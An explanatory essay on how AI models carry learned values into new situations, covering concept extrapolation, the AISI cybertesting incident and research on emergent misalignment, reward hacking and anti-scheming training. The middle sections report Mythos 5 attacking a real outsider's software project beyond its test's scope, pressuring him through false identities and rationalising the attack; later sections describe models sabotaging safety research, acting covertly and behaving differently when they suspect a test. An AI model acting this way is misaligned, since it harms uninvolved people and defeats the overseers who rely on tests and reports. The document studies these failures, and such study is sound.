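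One of Armstrong's examples is inertial mass. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the force on it divided by its acceleration, which is the same at any speed. In special relativity, this ratio depends on the object's speed and the direction of the force. For an object with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light, the ratio is 1.25 kg if you push it sideways and about 1.95 kg if you push it forwards. At the speed of a car, both ratios agree with the rest mass to within about two parts in a hundred trillion, so physicists couldn't have used everyday measurements to decide which of the three "mass" should refer to. They eventually settled on the rest mass. Armstrong thinks that concepts in physics usually have one clear successor, but he allows that there may have been others that physicists discarded, as there were for mass.

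Armstrong's example of a value is the line "all men are created equal" from the American Declaration of Independence. Its writers did not intend to give women the vote, but Armstrong thinks the suffragettes' cause follows fairly directly from their words. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, but he relies on present-day values to say so, and he concedes that judging whether a value has extended well depends on values that must themselves be extended.

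#### Comparing the old model with the new one

Armstrong has a toy formalism for describing these changes. A model of the world consists of some features and a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the old features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and the new ones the positions and speeds of its atoms. The method then has three steps:

1. Write down how each description in the new features translates into the old ones. For example, the atoms' impacts on the walls add up to a pressure.
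2. Use this translation to turn the new model's probabilities into probabilities for the old features.
3. Compare these with the probabilities the old model gave.

If the two match exactly, the new model only adds detail. Any difference means the old model contained errors, and the size of the difference measures how badly the old model fits. The ideal gas law, for instance, leaves out the attraction between molecules and the space they take up, while the van der Waals law includes both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two laws give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In a one-litre container, the ideal law gives 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals law gives 22.1.

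The formalism can show where an old concept stops working, but not what should replace it. Armstrong isn't sure it is useful except as an aid to thinking. It can describe both cases where extrapolation is easy and cases where it is hopeless, so he thinks experiments are needed to find out how hard it is to extend human values.

#### When several extensions fit

Armstrong describes a simple image task in which one handwritten digit sits above another. In training, both digits are 0 or both are 1, and the AI has to say which. It could use hundreds of features besides the two that people see, the upper digit and the lower one, because a single curve of either digit is enough to get every answer right. This is the same underdetermination as in the addition example. Armstrong's partial remedy is to show the AI unlabelled pictures in which a 0 sits above a 1. These show which features can give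 different answers, though not which answer is right, so the AI can list the candidate features and ask which one is intended.

Filan objects that there will always be too many candidates. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want one forever, or only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and then want a low one. Their behaviour so far fits both. Armstrong replies that a preference about to reverse should leave some trace in the person's behaviour, and that if there is no trace we should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore the idea that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday.

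That reply deals with arbitrary extensions, but sometimes several competing extensions are reasonable. If Neanderthals had survived, people could have disagreed in good faith about which human rights applied to them. Armstrong suggests compromising between such candidates by giving each one diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. If an AI divides 100 units of resources between two possible goals, a 99–1 split scores ln 99 + ln 1 ≈ 4.6, while an even split scores 2 ln 50 ≈ 7.8. He calls this a placeholder for a better method and accepts that it fails when two candidates are exact opposites.

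### Judging a case and acting on the judgement

A value taught in training can fail in a new situation in two ways. A model that has learned not to deceive users might not recognise a misleading chart as deception because its concept of deception is too narrow. It might also call the chart deceptive when asked but still draw it, which would mean that the concept covers the chart but does not guide what the model does. More examples of deceptive charts might fix the first fault but not the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test both the model's judgement and its action on the same case, much as they did when comparing how well models explain and use a concept.

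Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system remains competent in a new setting but pursues a wrong goal that had produced the right behaviour in training. Armstrong's example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still went to the far right. They had learned "go right" as a shortcut, which affected their goal but not their ability to run and jump.

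Goal misgeneralisation describes behaviour, so either fault could cause it. The CoinRun agent may never have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, or it may have represented the coin well but chosen its moves on some other basis. Nobody can ask the agent which explanation is right, but a language model can answer questions, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have used that ability to study a serious failure.

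### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and tried to compromise a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also used false identities to pressure that person. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

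Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the test ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. These conditions made the attack possible but don't explain why the model chose to carry it out.

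Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it was simply mistaken, it may have applied its concept of harm correctly to a false premise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a long task involves more text than a model can hold, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that implied the maintainer was fictional. They then added 0 to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each summary in a simulated environment with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

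With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was already more likely than not to answer, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A direct prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model facts from which it could conclude that the attack was wrong.

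The experiment begins with an attack already under way, so it is better evidence of how hard it was to make the model abandon a plan than of why the model adopted one. The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said that continuing would harm real people. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

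#### How the models justified it

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was released in June 2026.

In another 17%, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible test designer would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The moral judgement is correct, but the model assumes that the attack is part of the test, and so treats the wrongness of attacking a stranger as evidence that nobody real is involved. This doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure, because the concept extends to the case and influences the reasoning, but the model changes its view of the facts to suit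 the plan.

All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, whether or not the beliefs that helped them finish were true. They lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this explanation.

Anthropic had separately investigated earlier incidents in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude had much more reason to think its targets were simulated in those incidents, but according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found the same bias towards that conclusion.

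#### Why a low attack rate can mislead

The AISI team also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an unrelated outsider. They recorded how often a model tried to complete the attack, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to complete the attack | Main reason for not doing so |
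|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be wrong. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might well have attacked. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

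The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

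### When bad behaviour transfers too well

Bad training sometimes spreads far beyond the task it involved, even though the AISI results suggest that good training can fail to carry over to an unfamiliar task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions selected for the paper, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how far the change had spread.

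Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also did not produce it when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. The model was trained to write the same flawed code with or without this request, but writing it betrayed the user only when the user had given no innocent reason for wanting it. This is strong evidence that the model connected the examples through something like a concept of ill intent, which it then applied to subjects unrelated to programming. As in out-of-context reasoning, no training example stated the general idea.

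A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), suggests why the model learned the general idea instead of a narrow habit. OpenAI researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that they associated with a toxic character. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. The model had probably learned to represent such characters from its pretraining text, so the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment only had to make one of them more active.

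Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. They succeeded only when they penalised changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model became misaligned more generally, which fitted the data more efficiently. This agrees with the argument from compression, although here the simpler rule is undesirable.

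*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found the same asymmetry in a more realistic setting. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and it began to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. They then gave it ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

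### Teaching reasons as well as examples

A model may be more likely to apply a value in new situations if its training explains the reasons for it. From examples of refusals alone, the model has to infer what the refused requests have in common, which an explanation would make explicit. Research on factual knowledge gives some support for this idea, since a model trained in a procedure for recalling facts could use it on new facts.

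Anthropic's earlier method, constitutional AI, had models judge answers against a list of principles. The company later trained Claude on a long document that explains what it wants from the model and why. This change doesn't show that giving reasons helps, because Anthropic also changed many other things between models.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini written principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. In test situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may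 not carry over to situations that don't look like tests. The models also practised on examples while learning the principles, so the results can't show how much the principles and the practice each contributed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a more direct effect of framing when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this particular exercise. The model cheated just as much, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Like Betley and colleagues' result with the computer security class, this shows that the apparent meaning of an action affects what a model generalises from it. But the experiment concerns permission for a bad act, and a model might respond differently to reasons for a good one. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same cases and decisions, give reasons to only one copy, and test both on tasks unlike any in training.

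### Broadening the training set

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes the simpler remedy of training models on a much wider range of moral decisions. It argues that researchers should ask how far a new case is from the training data and in what respect. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. Forks with two or six tines are riskier because they fall outside the training range on one feature. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, differs in several ways. The post compares a chatbot that ends up running the world to this last case.

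The proposal would therefore also train the model on decisions that developers would rather not leave to extrapolation. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could steer the people around it towards a world that almost everyone would prefer. Training would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the task and its setting. The post cites a 2016 project in which a drone trained in simulated rooms with widely varying walls, lighting and furniture could then fly in real ones.

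The post is an argument and reports no experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results support part of it, because more diverse safety training was one of the changes that reduced misalignment in their models. The AISI study suggests a gap that such training could fill by including cases in which a model learns, well into a task, that its plan would hurt someone. But a model trained on many such scenarios might get better at recognising them as tests.

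The main concern raised in the post is that this training could amount to lying to the model. If a developer trains a model to seek power ruthlessly and then trains it to conclude "I am a helpful assistant who would never seek power", a model that reasons well may notice the conflict and decide that the last lesson was wrong. Real training is less extreme, but it rewards several things at once, including solving hard problems and keeping users engaged. Concepts with unclear boundaries are another difficulty. A model that takes helpfulness seriously might notice that humans are only a small fraction of the beings it could help, and its developers may not agree on what it should conclude.

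### Whether stronger transfer would make models safer

If concepts transfer poorly, the values that developers teach are fragile. A model may pass every test of its values in conversation and then ignore them on a long technical task, as the models in the AISI and Anthropic experiments did. On this view, anything that helps models use concepts in unfamiliar settings improves safety.

Emergent misalignment suggests that models readily carry concepts over to new situations. Training on six thousand pieces of flawed code affected a model's answers about ruling the world only because the model connected the two so readily. A model with weaker transfer might have written bad code and otherwise behaved normally. As transfer improves, mistakes in a small part of the training data could do more damage, though sound lessons could also do more good.

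Better transfer would also make models more capable, since the same ability lets them apply a mathematical idea or a hacking technique in a new setting. Armstrong cites the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's worry that at some point capabilities will generalise more easily than values. A model could then become effective in situations where its values no longer guide it. The broadening post mentions the opposite view, that people can apply their existing values to a new situation as soon as they can understand and influence it, and accepts that this is true of some people in some situations. Mythos 5 is a counterexample among models, because it carried on with the attack even though it understood the situation well enough to say that a real person would be harmed.
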